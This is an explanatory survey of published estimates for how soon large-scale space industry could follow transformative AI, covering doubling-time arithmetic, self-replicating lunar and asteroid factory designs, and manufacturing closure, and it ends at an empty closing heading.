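# How long from transformative AI to large-scale space industry: the published estimates compared

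## What the estimates measure and how doubling times turn into dates

Large-scale space industry means mining, manufacturing and energy capture in the Solar System beyond Earth, on a scale that is significant relative to Earth's own economy. Futurists, engineers, economists and AI strategy researchers have estimated how soon it could follow the arrival of advanced AI, reasoning that AI-controlled robots could build mines and factories where sending human workers is impractical. Their estimates range from weeks to centuries. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about how fast machines can build more machines, but much of it arises because the estimates use different starting and ending events.

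### Where the clock starts

The loosest starting point is transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky defined it in a 2016 post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing the technology behind such a transition, or if it could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would also qualify if they caused a change that large. Karnofsky deliberately kept the term broad so that a system that only sped up a few important sciences could count.

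Readers tended to underestimate how large a change the definition of transformative AI implies. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, blamed loose talk of a "4th industrial revolution" and charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being, on which the original industrial revolution dwarfs the Black Death and both world wars. His charts show the intended size of the change but not how anyone would recognise it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to cause change comparable to the industrial revolution. This vagueness is a particular problem for estimates of the time from transformative AI to large-scale space industry, because if a boom in robot-built factories is what persuades people that AI is transformative, part of the industrial growth will have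 happened before the measured period begins.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower term. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses it for AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use it for AI that performs above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system that matched good professionals but cost ten times as much to run would meet only the second definition, and investors would have little reason to build robots for it to control.

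Other estimates count from the automation of AI research itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Superintelligence is a higher bar, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Whether the two arrive at nearly the same time depends on whether AI research done by AI speeds up further AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that improvements in software alone would lead to accelerating progress. Without that acceleration, the two events could be years apart, and two estimates that both claim to count from "advanced AI" would differ by those years even if they agreed on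 how long space industry takes to develop.

The last starting point is the arrival of robots that match human workers. Binder thinks AGI more or less gets us there, because an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a machine, and industrial arms have exceeded human precision and strength for over half a century. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note, allows for a longer gap between AGI and such robots. Physical tasks are more varied than the cognitive tasks in a field like AI research, data on them is expensive to gather, and even after someone builds a perfect humanoid robot, it would take years to produce millions. An estimate that starts from capable robots leaves out this gap.

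As of late 2026, AI has not reached any of the stricter starting points, though automated research looks close. The evaluator METR recently estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Robots are further behind. Carscoops reported in *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) that BMW concedes the humanoid on trial at its South Carolina plant is still slower than the people it might replace.

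### From a doubling time to a date

Any estimate of the time from AI to space industry contains a delay, a doubling time and a number of doublings, whether or not its author separates them.

The delay lasts from the starting event until machines off the Earth begin to multiply. It includes designing the equipment, building up robot production on Earth, and launching and commissioning the seed, the first equipment delivered from Earth. These steps take time even on optimistic assumptions. When Binder models AGI arriving today, total economic output takes several years to double the first time, because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools needed to make more are scarce. He also calls a few years of diffusion, the spread of a technology from first working version to wide use, a rounding error next to the uncertainty over whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. That is fair when estimating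 a calendar year, but an estimate of the interval after AGI excludes the uncertainty about AGI's date, so the years of diffusion count in full.

The doubling time is how long a stock of robots, factories or power plants takes to double when it is used to build more of itself. It depends on how much of the output is reinvested. In Binder's model, a fully automated economy doubles about once a year at its maximum rate, but every 20 months if it reinvests only half its output. The doubling time also depends on which stock the author is counting. In his model of the early build-out, robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years, while electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time.

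The number of doublings follows from the seed and the target, the size at which the author stops the clock. Authors choose very different milestones, from a first lunar factory to a Dyson swarm, which is a vast number of solar collectors around the Sun. After n doublings a seed has grown by a factor of 2ⁿ, so the n that reaches the target is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the seed. Putting the parts together gives the total time T:

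T = delay + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ seed)

Suppose the seed has a mass of 10⁹ kg and the target is 10²³ kg, about a third of the mass of Mercury. The industry must grow by a factor of 10¹⁴, or about 47 doublings. With no delay, the growth takes about 47 years at one doubling a year, 4 years at one a month, and under a year at one a week.

A seed of 10⁹ kg (a million tonnes) is a generous assumption, since it is more than 2,000 times the mass of the International Space Station. Starting from a thousand tonnes instead adds only ten doublings, as the table shows. The table's top row uses a doubling time of six years, Forethought's figure for the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots.

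| Doubling time | Growth to 10²³ kg from a seed of 10⁹ kg | Growth to 10²³ kg from a seed of 10⁶ kg |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | about 280 years | about 340 years |
| 1 year | about 47 years | about 57 years |
| 1 month | about 4 years | just under 5 years |
| 1 week | about 11 months | about 13 months |

The doubling time alone produces most of the range from weeks to centuries. A thousandfold error in the seed or the target matters much less, because it shifts the answer by only about ten doublings. Ten doublings still take ten years if each takes a year, so the choice of milestone matters in the slower estimates but makes very little difference in the fastest ones.

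The delay before replication starts matters more when doublings are faster. A five-year delay accounts for more than four-fifths of the total time with weekly doublings, but about a tenth with yearly doublings. If replication is very fast, the total time therefore depends mostly on what happens before it starts, which tends to be the part of the problem with the least calculation behind it.

### What a fixed doubling time leaves out

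The formula uses a constant doubling time, but few authors expect it to stay constant. Forethought expects growth to speed up as producers learn to make robots more cheaply. It suggests, based on the cost histories of other industries, that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled, with three doublings as the figure for the economy as a whole. If the doubling time starts at one year, halves after every three doublings and never falls below a week, the growth in the Mercury example takes about six and a half years instead of 47. It takes just under three years if the doubling time halves after every doubling, and about ten if it halves after every five.

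These large reductions rest on thin evidence. Forethought found no trustworthy data for robots, and the calculation assumes that a learning curve continues through many more doublings than the factory data behind it cover. Without the one-week floor, the calculated doubling time would soon shrink to minutes. Growth could also slow, because the richest ores and best sites are used first and an industry short of one input can grow only as fast as the supply of that input.

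Shortages could limit a young industry on the Moon or an asteroid more than they limit the economy on Earth. On Earth, Binder expects only oil to run truly short, and mining is such a small share of output, about 1%, that even large increases in its cost would slow growth little. But if a space industry must import even a small fraction of its parts, perhaps its computer chips, it cannot keep doubling faster than Earth's capacity to make and ship those parts doubles.

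Transport time also limits growth. Cargo produces nothing during the months it spends travelling between planets, so a fleet of machines can double every week only by using local materials and power. Faster factories don't shorten the time it takes to send the surplus elsewhere.

Waste heat also limits growth on Earth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse put human energy production at roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as that sunlight would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Energy production would reach that level after about twelve doublings. Growth on the scale of the Mercury example would therefore have to happen almost entirely off the Earth. Machines there would still need to get rid of waste heat, and in a vacuum they can do so only by radiating it away.

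### The kinds of evidence

The published estimates draw on six kinds of evidence, which inform different parts of the formula. Engineering designs specify what a self-building factory would contain and how quickly it could copy itself, which gives a seed and a doubling time. Economic models derive a doubling time from data on how much machinery today's industries need to make more machinery. Physical limits and analogies from biology indicate how short a doubling time could be. Forethought cites fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, though Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), considers such comparisons weak evidence on their own. Market forecasts project the growth of the space business from present prices and demand. Historical rates of invention and adoption are most useful for estimating the delay. Expert judgement usually supplies only a total. Karnofsky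 complains that respondents to surveys on the arrival of AI mostly answer off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts that anyone could check, and the same problem applies here.

Many of the engineering designs are exploratory engineering, K. Eric Drexler's term for working out from known physics whether a technology that nobody can yet build is possible, and how it might perform. In a passage that Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Drexler contrasts "the timeless implications of known physical law" with the time-bound consequences of human actions. Epoch AI cites successes of the method. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for rocket motion and argued in 1903 that liquid fuels could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first got to space. Arthur C. Clarke described a network of three communications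 satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked these examples to suit its case and that the full list of attempts might look much worse.

Those two cases also show that the method does not predict how long it will take to build the first working version. Tsiolkovsky's equation was right, but a reader in 1903 could not have used it to predict a wait of four decades. Similarly, a design can show that a factory could double its mass in a year once it is running, without showing how long people or AIs would need to get the first one running.

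Epoch AI's remedy is to add explicit assumptions about AI. A researcher would define one technology concretely, state how many AI workers there are and how capable and fast they are, and then estimate how long they would need to develop it. This approach can help even with superintelligence, because if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. But smarter AIs might still succeed where expert-level ones failed. Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt at such an analysis, Binder's work on energy production after AGI. He designs a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and finds that it could double on a scale of weeks, compared with about a year by his calculation for a whole industrial economy.

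## Engineering studies of industry that builds itself on the Moon

Several engineers have designed factories that would be sent to space as a small seed and build the rest of themselves from local rock. The factories' doubling times range from two months to five years. Most of these engineers did not have AGI in mind and counted from a launch or a landing, so their schedules do not directly show how long space industry would take after AI arrives. Inferring that time requires separating the steps that abundant AI labour would speed up from those that depend on sunlight, machinery or transport.

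### NASA's 100-tonne lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, NASA gathered researchers at the University of Santa Clara to study automation in space. The resulting report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), includes a design for a lunar factory that could copy itself. A 100-tonne seed would land and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would strip-mine the soil around it, chemical plants would separate the soil into useful elements, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble parts under a canopy of solar cells. Once the factory had grown enough, it would switch from copying itself to making goods such as oxygen, rocket fuel, metals and components for solar power satellites.

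The team assumed a replication time of one year as a reasonable trial value. They also chose the seed mass of 100 tonnes, partly because four Apollo missions could have landed about that much. They then estimated that making 100 tonnes of factory parts in a year would take between 63 and 146 tonnes of machinery. Since 100 tonnes falls inside that range, they considered feasibility "at least tentatively demonstrated". The range implies a replication time of about eight months to a year and a half, and the team warned that the component figures behind it were crude.

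A year of work also takes two calendar years, because the factory runs on sunlight and stands idle through the two-week lunar night. The first working year produces nothing, since the robots spend it unpacking the seed and melting soil into foundation slabs. After that, Freitas and Gilbreath give two growth curves. Under plain doubling, each factory spends a working year building one copy of itself. Under "fast" growth, all the factories work together on the next copy and new equipment starts producing as soon as it is ready. N factories then need only 1/N of a year to add another, so the time to reach N factories is

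T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

For large N, this means growth by a factor of about 2.7 per working year, or a doubling roughly every 17 calendar months.

| Calendar years after landing | Working years | Yearly output, plain doubling | Yearly output, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,600 tonnes | 8,300 tonnes |
| 20 | 10 | 51,200 tonnes | 1.2 million tonnes |
| 30 | 15 | 1.6 million tonnes | 184 million tonnes |
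| 40 | 20 | 52 million tonnes | 27 billion tonnes |

The study's best-known claim, that output could reach a million tonnes a year in ten years, is based on the fast curve and counts only working years. With plain doubling, reaching that output would take almost 30 calendar years.

The Moon's surface has room for about three billion seed factories. The fast curve reaches that number after about 45 calendar years, and plain doubling reaches it after about 65. Those factories would have a combined mass of about 3 × 10¹⁴ kg, hundreds of millions of times less than the 10²³ kg in the earlier Mercury example. Industry on the scale of the Mercury example would have to dig far deeper or spread into open space.

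AI would supply software able to run and repair a factory unattended, the part of this design that nobody could have built in 1980. The hardware to run it is no longer an obstacle. The team estimated that the seed's computers would need about 272 gigabits of memory, which now fits on a cheap memory card. AI-run robots might also shorten the year of unpacking and speed up assembly. But better labour would not make a chemical plant of a given size process more soil or shorten the lunar night. Building on certain peaks near the lunar poles would help with the night, because they get enough sun to run equipment about 70% of the time. A year's worth of operation would then take about 17 calendar months instead of 24.

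Some others in the field at the time were less optimistic about replication. Freitas and Gilbreath also describe a proposal from a workshop at Pajaro Dunes for "the Hive", a colony of mining and manufacturing robots in the asteroid belt. It would start copying itself in 2040, with each copy taking five years, and there would be a thousand colonies by 2080, though doubling every five years would give only 256. Neither group had a working machine on which to test its estimate of two or five calendar years per copy.

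### Starting with 12 tonnes

A seed that can copy itself has to be heavy, because it must include every machine needed to make all the others. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) propose starting with lighter equipment that cannot copy itself. This equipment builds a cruder second generation, which builds a better third, and so on until the industry needs nothing from Earth. They compare this to landing 18th-century industry on the Moon and advancing it to the 21st century in a few decades, with Earth supplying the knowledge.

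The first set of equipment has a mass of 7.7 tonnes and consists of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. Together they turn 20 kg of lunar soil an hour into 4 kg of parts. The second generation is 2.5 times as heavy for the same capacity, because the first can make only poor alloys. By the fourth generation, the materials are good enough that the extra mass is no longer needed.

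| Generation | Who controls the robots | What the industry adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People on Earth or at a lunar outpost | Gases, water, crude metals, ceramics, solar cells |
| 2 | People on Earth | Plastics, rubber, simple electronic components |
| 3 | People on Earth, with trials of autonomy | Circuit boards, using chips from Earth |
| 4 | AI under close supervision | Advanced materials and the machines that make chips |
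| 5 | AI under loose supervision | Computer chips, and robots for the asteroid belt |
| 6 | AI, almost without supervision | Everything the industry needs |

Operators on Earth could control the first robots remotely because a signal takes only about 2.5 seconds to go to the Moon and back. An operator would handle objects in a simulated copy of the site, and the robot on the Moon would imitate the operator's movements as closely as it could. This would not work in the asteroid belt, where the round trip takes half an hour or more, so the robots must become autonomous before the industry can spread there. Metzger and colleagues took their dates for robot autonomy from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots with roughly the learning ability of a mouse by 2030 and human-level ones by 2050. The lunar phase needs only the mouse-level robots. On their account, the first factories could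 start growing well before AGI, and part of the work might already be finished when it arrives.

The model is a spreadsheet that tracks mass, energy and production time through successive generations, which are two years apart in the main runs. In one case, the Moon receives 12 tonnes over about 20 years and ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In another, it receives 41 tonnes and ends up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots, so just over three times the cargo seems to produce more than 250 times the equipment.

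The difference comes from manufacturing speed, not cargo. Both cases begin with the same kind of equipment, but the machines manufacture at full speed in the larger case and average half speed in the smaller one. Metzger and colleagues include the slower case to leave time for experiments, or for slow robots to catch up with assembly. The model retires most equipment after one generation, so each generation must replace the last before the industry can grow. At half speed, replacement uses up most of the output, and the total stays near 100 tonnes for several generations. The loss also compounds, since halving output six times in a row leaves an industry 64 times smaller. Fixed jobs, such as making 80 tonnes of construction equipment, also take a larger share of a small industry's output. The faster industry needs more cargo because it builds more machines while electronics and robots still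 come from Earth.

The 12-tonne case is much smaller, but Metzger and colleagues estimate that it runs only about eight years behind the larger one, because it can grow just as quickly once it no longer depends on Earth. Neither case ends with large-scale space industry, and the smaller one finishes with less than half the mass of the International Space Station.

They note that the plateau near 100 tonnes matches the seed mass in NASA's 1980 study, and take this as a sign that both figures have the right order of magnitude. The match is weak support, since the NASA team picked 100 tonnes partly for convenience.

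#### What the model is sensitive to

Printing speed matters most. In the main runs, each 3D printer is assumed to make 0.5 kg of parts an hour, while commercial machines at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At those lower speeds, a generation could take as long as ten years to build the next one. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting parts in them, which they think should easily reach 1 kg an hour. Sunlight also matters. If the equipment can run only 40% of the time instead of 70%, the final industry is less than a tenth of the size.

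They also varied how quickly robots assemble machines, which is the closest they come to testing the effect of better AI. In the standard case, a robot needs four to eight weeks of work to assemble each machine, depending on the generation. Making the robots three times as fast cuts the landed mass from 41 tonnes to about 12, even with the factories running at full speed, because the project needs fewer robots from Earth. Making them a third as fast raises it to about 83 tonnes, although the project could instead keep the cargo small by taking another six to eight years.

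These runs fix the time between generations at two years, so they cannot show how far excellent robots would shorten the schedule. The first set of printers, working 70% of the time, makes about 24 tonnes of parts a year. The heavier second generation has a mass of about 19 tonnes, so printing it takes nine or ten months even if assembly is instant. By this rough calculation, AI labour could remove perhaps half of the two-year interval. It would also remove the need for a growing staff of remote operators. If slow assembly caused the eight-year delay in the slower case, AI labour would remove much of that too. To go faster, the AIs would have to design machines that make more parts per kilogram of their own mass.

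#### From the Moon to the asteroid belt

The fifth generation sets aside material for six spacecraft, which would carry 72 tonnes of equipment and robots to the asteroid belt. Reaching Ceres, the belt's largest body, would take about 1,400 tonnes of propellant, a small part of what the lunar chemical plants could make. A fuel-saving route to Ceres takes about 15 months.

The spreadsheet stops at this point, and the rest is a simple extrapolation. The fifth generation uses about 10¹⁵ joules a year. Metzger and colleagues triple this every year and find that the industry would pass the energy use of the United States (about 10²⁰ joules a year) within 11 years. It would use a million times as much as the United States after another 12 years, and a billion times as much a decade after that. With two-year generations, the fifth is running about ten years after the first landing, so the industry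 would pass US energy use roughly two decades after landing in the fast case and three in the slow one.

Tripling each year means doubling about every seven and a half months. This is the fastest growth the lunar results allow, since each set of equipment in the model makes at most two new sets a year. This rate also doesn't account for the retirement of old equipment or the much larger solar arrays needed in the asteroid belt, where sunlight is weaker. If the industry only doubled each year, growing from the fifth generation to a million times the energy use of the United States would take about 37 years instead of 23.

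### Turning an asteroid into a space station

Jensen (2023), in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, proposes a much larger first project with even fewer starting machines. A single rocket would carry a base station, four robots called spiders and several thousand circuit boards to an asteroid. The spiders would build more spiders around the imported boards. They would make everything else from the asteroid, including tools and simple mechanical helpers at about the level of 18th- or 19th-century technology. Most of the structure would be glass made from melted rock, which avoids the expense of refining metal.

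In Jensen's simulation, the number of spiders grows from four to 3,000, and they produce over 23,500 other pieces of equipment. In about 12 years they convert an asteroid the size of Atira, about five kilometres long, into the frame of a rotating station almost five kilometres across. The station could eventually house more than 700,000 people, though later crews would have to add air, heating and lighting.

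Replication plays a fairly small part in this plan. Going from four spiders to 3,000 takes fewer than ten doublings, and growth then stops unless Earth sends more circuit boards. The rest of the schedule depends on how much rock a limited number of machines can process. Jensen estimates that Atira contains about 5.5 billion cubic metres of building material. If the station used all of it, each spider and piece of equipment would have to handle an average of nearly 90 tonnes a day for the full 12 years. In the lunar model of Metzger and colleagues, the entire first set of equipment processes about half a tonne a day. Even if the station needs only a tenth of the material, the machines would have to be very productive for equipment built with 19th-century methods, and they would process little in the early years, when there are few of them.

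Abundant AI labour would make it possible to start the plan, but would not do much to shorten the 12 years, because the plan already assumes robots that work without human help. Factories on Earth could also supply more circuit boards, and a second or third rocketload would let the spiders keep multiplying for longer, though the plan would then need more than the single launch that makes it look cheap.

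### The years before the first landing

All of these schedules leave out most of the time needed to develop the equipment. The 1980 team proposed to begin with a robot that assembles a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and estimated that this would take about five years and $5 million to $50 million. The robot would then have to build its copy from metal bars and sheets, and finally from raw soil, which the team expected to be hardest. They gave no date for that stage and recommended that NASA pay for a forecast.

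One published plan scheduled its first pilot plants for 2000, then ten years away, but more than a quarter of a century after that date there are still none. The plan, included in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, is for a partly self-replicating industry split between the Moon and orbit, starting from a seed of less than 50 tonnes. Seven doublings would let it process about 100,000 tonnes of lunar material a year. Each doubling might take as little as two months, so the growth could be over in 14 months.

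Part of the delay was a lack of money, which better engineering would not fix on its own. Estimates of the startup cost vary widely. Metzger and colleagues estimate that launching 12 tonnes of lunar equipment would cost about $0.5 billion, but this covers only the trip to low Earth orbit and excludes technology development and remote operators' wages. *Are self replicating machines feasible* assumes $2 billion to land a one-tonne seed, some 50 times as much per kilogram. It argues that the price hardly matters once the seed has made a thousand copies of itself, which takes fewer than seven generations. That is true of the average cost, but someone still has to pay for the first seed before knowing whether it will replicate.

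These projects could have gone ahead without autonomous software. Space Settlement Progress' *Interview with Mikhail Shubov* proposes that people guide self-replicating factories remotely, because fully autonomous ones may be many decades away. That estimate now looks too long for the software, though less clearly so for the robots. But remote guidance was always available for the Moon, and nobody has yet used it to build even a small factory there. This suggests that AGI would shorten the delay mainly by making engineering cheap and fast, and by giving investors a reason to want the factories. AI engineers could test thousands of designs in simulation before anyone launched one, but they would still have to run a refinery in lunar dust for months to find out how quickly it wears out.

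## How much of itself a space factory can make

Manufacturing closure is the share of its own parts, usually by mass, that a space industry can make from local materials. It affects how much the need for imports limits the industry's growth. An industry with 100% closure can double as fast as its own machines and power supply allow, while at 95% its growth eventually depends on how much cargo Earth can send. Projections of doubling every few weeks therefore assume complete or nearly complete closure. The last few per cent consist mostly of the parts that are hardest to make.

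### How imports limit growth

Suppose an industry makes a share c of its mass locally. Every tonne of growth then takes 1 − c tonnes of imports, so if Earth can deliver I tonnes a year,

largest possible growth per year = I ÷ (1 − c)

Suppose deliveries are 100,000 tonnes a year and the target is a billion (10⁹) tonnes of industry. Those deliveries would be more than 100 times the average rate from 1990 to 2010. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, puts all the payload launched into space in that period at 16,200 tonnes, or about 800 tonnes a year.

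| Closure | Largest growth per year | Time to 10⁹ tonnes, constant deliveries | Time to 10⁹ tonnes, deliveries doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 million tonnes | 1,000 years | about 10 years |
| 95% | 2 million tonnes | 500 years | about 9 years |
| 99% | 10 million tonnes | 100 years | about 6½ years |
| 99.9% | 100 million tonnes | 10 years | about 3½ years |
| 99.99% | 1 billion tonnes | 1 year | 1 year |

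Going from 95% to 99.99% sounds like a small improvement, but it cuts imports by a factor of 500.

The limit takes effect only once the industry is large. With 95% closure and constant deliveries, an industry that doubles every year can keep doubling until it reaches about 2 million tonnes. After that it can add only 2 million tonnes a year, however good its machines are. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it may be cheaper to stop at 90–95% closure and import the rest. That makes sense for their 100-tonne lunar factory, which would need 5 to 10 tonnes of imports for each copy. An industry adding a billion tonnes a year would have to import at least 50 million tonnes a year at the same level of closure.

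Wear makes the limit stricter. If machines last ten years and their replacements need the same share of imports, an industry with 95% closure stops growing at 20 million tonnes, because by then replacements use up all the deliveries. With 99.9% closure, it would approach but never reach a billion tonnes. Salvaging chips and other imported parts from old machines would raise both limits.

Deliveries would probably grow, since robots that can build factories on Earth can also build rockets. In the table's last column, Earth sends 100,000 tonnes in the first year and doubles its deliveries every year. At 95% closure, the wait falls from 500 years to about nine, though Earth would have to send about 25 million tonnes in the ninth year. If deliveries doubled every two years, the wait would be about 15 years.

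Some cheap launch methods would not help much. Shubov describes a gas-filled gun that could launch 50,000 tonnes a year at $2.50 per kilogram, though at full size it is still only a theoretical concept. Its acceleration would destroy fragile electronics, which are among the imports the factory would need most.

Growing deliveries can make up for mediocre closure when the target is a billion tonnes, but not when it is much larger. An industry of 10²³ kg, as in the earlier Mercury example, would need 5 × 10²¹ kg of imports at 95% closure, more than three times the mass of Earth's oceans. At 99.99% closure it would still need 10¹⁹ kg.

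### What a closure percentage leaves out

Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. A factory with all three can make all its own parts, generate enough power in the right form, and control every process without outside help. It must also make enough of each part, and do so fast enough.

Even for matter alone, the share of itself a factory can make can be very different when measured by mass than when measured by types of part. The RepRap, a 3D printer intended to copy itself, prints only its own plastic parts. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, writes in *Are self replicating machines feasible* that to copy itself fully it would also have to make metal rods, joints, motors, sensors and electronics.

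The hardest parts to make can be a small share of the total mass. Metzger and colleagues would first land 7.7 tonnes of equipment on the Moon, including about 390 kg of electronics, or 5%. A factory that could make everything on their list except electronics would have 95% closure by mass, but it would still need imported electronics to make a working excavator.

The number of part types also matters because a machine that makes one missing part may itself contain parts that the factory can't make. Freitas and Zachary (1981) give a test for whether the list of required part types ever stops growing. Suppose making each type adds, on average, k new types to the list. If k is 1 or more, the list grows forever. If k is less than 1, a list that starts with N types ends at N ÷ (1 − k), so 1,000 types become 2,000 if k is 0.5 and 100,000 if k is 0.99. Earth's economy makes all its own machines,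 so the list does end, but Freitas and Zachary note that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

Energy closure depends largely on solar cells, and engineers disagree about whether a young lunar industry could make them. Metzger and colleagues include a machine for making solar cells in the first delivery. Shubov thinks depositing semiconductor layers less than a micron thick may be too complicated for a lunar base, so he suggests importing the cells and making only their glass covers. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes nuclear fission using lunar resources, which would also provide power at night. But soil from the Moon's dark plains contains less than one part per million of uranium, so a factory would have to process more than a thousand tonnes of soil for each kilogram of uranium.

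AI could directly provide information closure, but this is also the easiest gap to fill from Earth, at least for a factory on the Moon, because instructions sent by radio take up no cargo space.

### Why some light parts are hard to make

Ellery estimates that a modern chip foundry costs around $10 billion. It uses about 30 physical and chemical processes and a large stock of reagents, and he considers it completely infeasible as part of a self-replicating system.

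Metzger and colleagues calculate that if a lunar industry imports only its chips, the mass launched from Earth still grows exponentially and within a few decades costs too much to launch. Their fifth generation therefore makes its own chips, though with fewer transistors per unit area than chips from Earth. A single chip plant could supply every site, so each new factory would not need its own.

In the plan by Metzger and colleagues, lunar industry makes 90% of its own electronics in the third generation of equipment, then 95%, 99% and finally 100%. If electronics remained 5% of total mass and were the only import, overall closure would rise from 99.5% to 99.75%, 99.95% and 100%. They chose the electronics percentages as targets and did not derive them from the design of a lunar foundry. They write that if the industry missed these targets, it could grow more slowly to keep imports affordable.

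Bearings are difficult to make because they must be very smooth and accurately shaped. Freitas and Gilbreath include ball bearings and precision instruments among the "vitamin parts", their term for small but essential imports. Ellery's team built a prototype motor from 3D-printed plastic parts, but the coarse printed layers caused so much friction that the team made the next version from aluminium and steel.

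Seals usually require rubber or plastic, and therefore carbon, which makes up only about 100 parts per million of lunar soil. Metzger and colleagues would get carbon from ice at the Moon's poles. *Ceramics* (2025), a review of materials for lunar industry, treats the shortage of polymers as a barrier to full industrialisation, partly because the usual methods of 3D printing ceramics need a polymer to hold the powder together.

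Reagents, the chemicals used to extract and purify materials, are a problem even if the factory recycles them. According to *Lunar Demandite* (2022), the Moon is short of copper, sodium and halogens, the group of elements that includes chlorine. Yet to make aluminium, the process in *Ceramics* dissolves anorthite, a common mineral in the lunar highlands, in hydrochloric acid. The reaction equations imply that each kilogram of aluminium takes about 5.4 kg of hydrogen chloride, nearly all of it chlorine by mass. If the factory loses 1% of this on each pass, it must import 54 g of replacement per kilogram of aluminium. That loss alone would keep an industry built of aluminium below 95% closure. To reach 99.99%, the factory could lose no more than about one part in 50,000 of the hydrogen chloride on each pass.

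### The published estimates

Nobody has built a factory that makes itself from raw rock, so the published figures come from designs, parts lists and chemistry. The 1980 NASA study estimates that a factory could make 90–96% of itself. This range comes from earlier studies of space factories that made particular products rather than copies of themselves. Those factories didn't have to make their own furnaces and machine tools, so the range may well be too high for a factory that copies itself.

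The team's own calculation covers only chemical elements. For each element, it works out how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to make a kilogram of machinery:

R = m ÷ (e × s)

Here m is the element's share of the finished machines, s is its share of the soil, and e is the fraction of it the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 93%. If the machines are half iron, R is about 4, because the soil is 13% iron. If they are 1% copper, R is about 750, because the soil contains only 14 parts per million of copper.

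The element with the highest R determines how much soil the whole factory must process. Freitas and Zachary report results for three lists of elements:

| Basis of the list | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram of machinery for 100% closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's lunar factory design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average US use of non-fuel resources | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Materials used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |

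On all three lists, the factory can get more than 90% of the mass it needs from 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery. Most of the digging is for the last few per cent, so a design that avoids rare elements can save much of it. This calculation covers the supply of elements, not the difficulty of making parts from them. For example, a fifth of the soil is silicon, so there is enough for chips, but making the chips is one of the hardest problems.

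Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, estimate closure for a probe of less than 100 kg that would copy itself from asteroid material. They chose which parts it would make and which it would bring. Each copy would use 23 kg of parts from Earth, including computers, sensors and solar cells, and 47 kg of parts made on site. They round this to 70% closure, though it is closer to 67%. The true figure is probably lower, because the 47 kg covers all the printing and mining equipment, including wiring and motor parts that they say should come from Earth. The probe could copy itself only until it ran out of the parts it had brought.

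Shubov's proposed "guided self-replicating factory" would make almost all of its own parts and import the most complicated machinery, but he gives no percentage. A factory on the Moon could be guided from Earth, but one on Mercury, on Mars or in the asteroid belt would need astronauts on site to run it. Shubov expects the number of astronauts to nearly double each time the factory doubles. After 10 to 12 doublings, the colony would have several million tonnes of structures and machinery and tens of thousands of astronauts.

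The metalworking machines would probably not limit this factory's growth. Shubov estimates that the sequence of machines that shapes and assembles metal parts could process its own mass in 12 to 20 days. But the total cargo from Earth might increase when exponential growth begins, partly because thousands of astronauts would arrive. AI-run robots would make most of these people unnecessary, along with their food, housing and transport. For this design, that could greatly reduce imports even if the factory made no additional types of part.

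Ellery's more recent work aims for complete or nearly complete closure by using as few materials as possible. A slide presentation by Ellery lists ten basic materials that could provide all the functions of a robotic spacecraft, with salt among the few imports. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* claims that adding material from asteroids would make full physical closure possible. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (Ellery 2024) suggests a seed of 10 tonnes, a tenth of the mass in the 1980 study. A seed that small has little room for specialised machines, so a few general-purpose ones would have to make nearly everything.

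Laboratory work has so far covered the first steps. *Ceramics* reports extracting alumina and silica from simulated highland soil, and turning the alumina into aluminium of 95% purity. Ellery (2025), in *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon*, reports making aluminium wire for 3D printing from simulated soil. A factory would still have to turn the wire into motors, sensors and controllers good enough to repeat the process.

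### Whether AI would remove the problem

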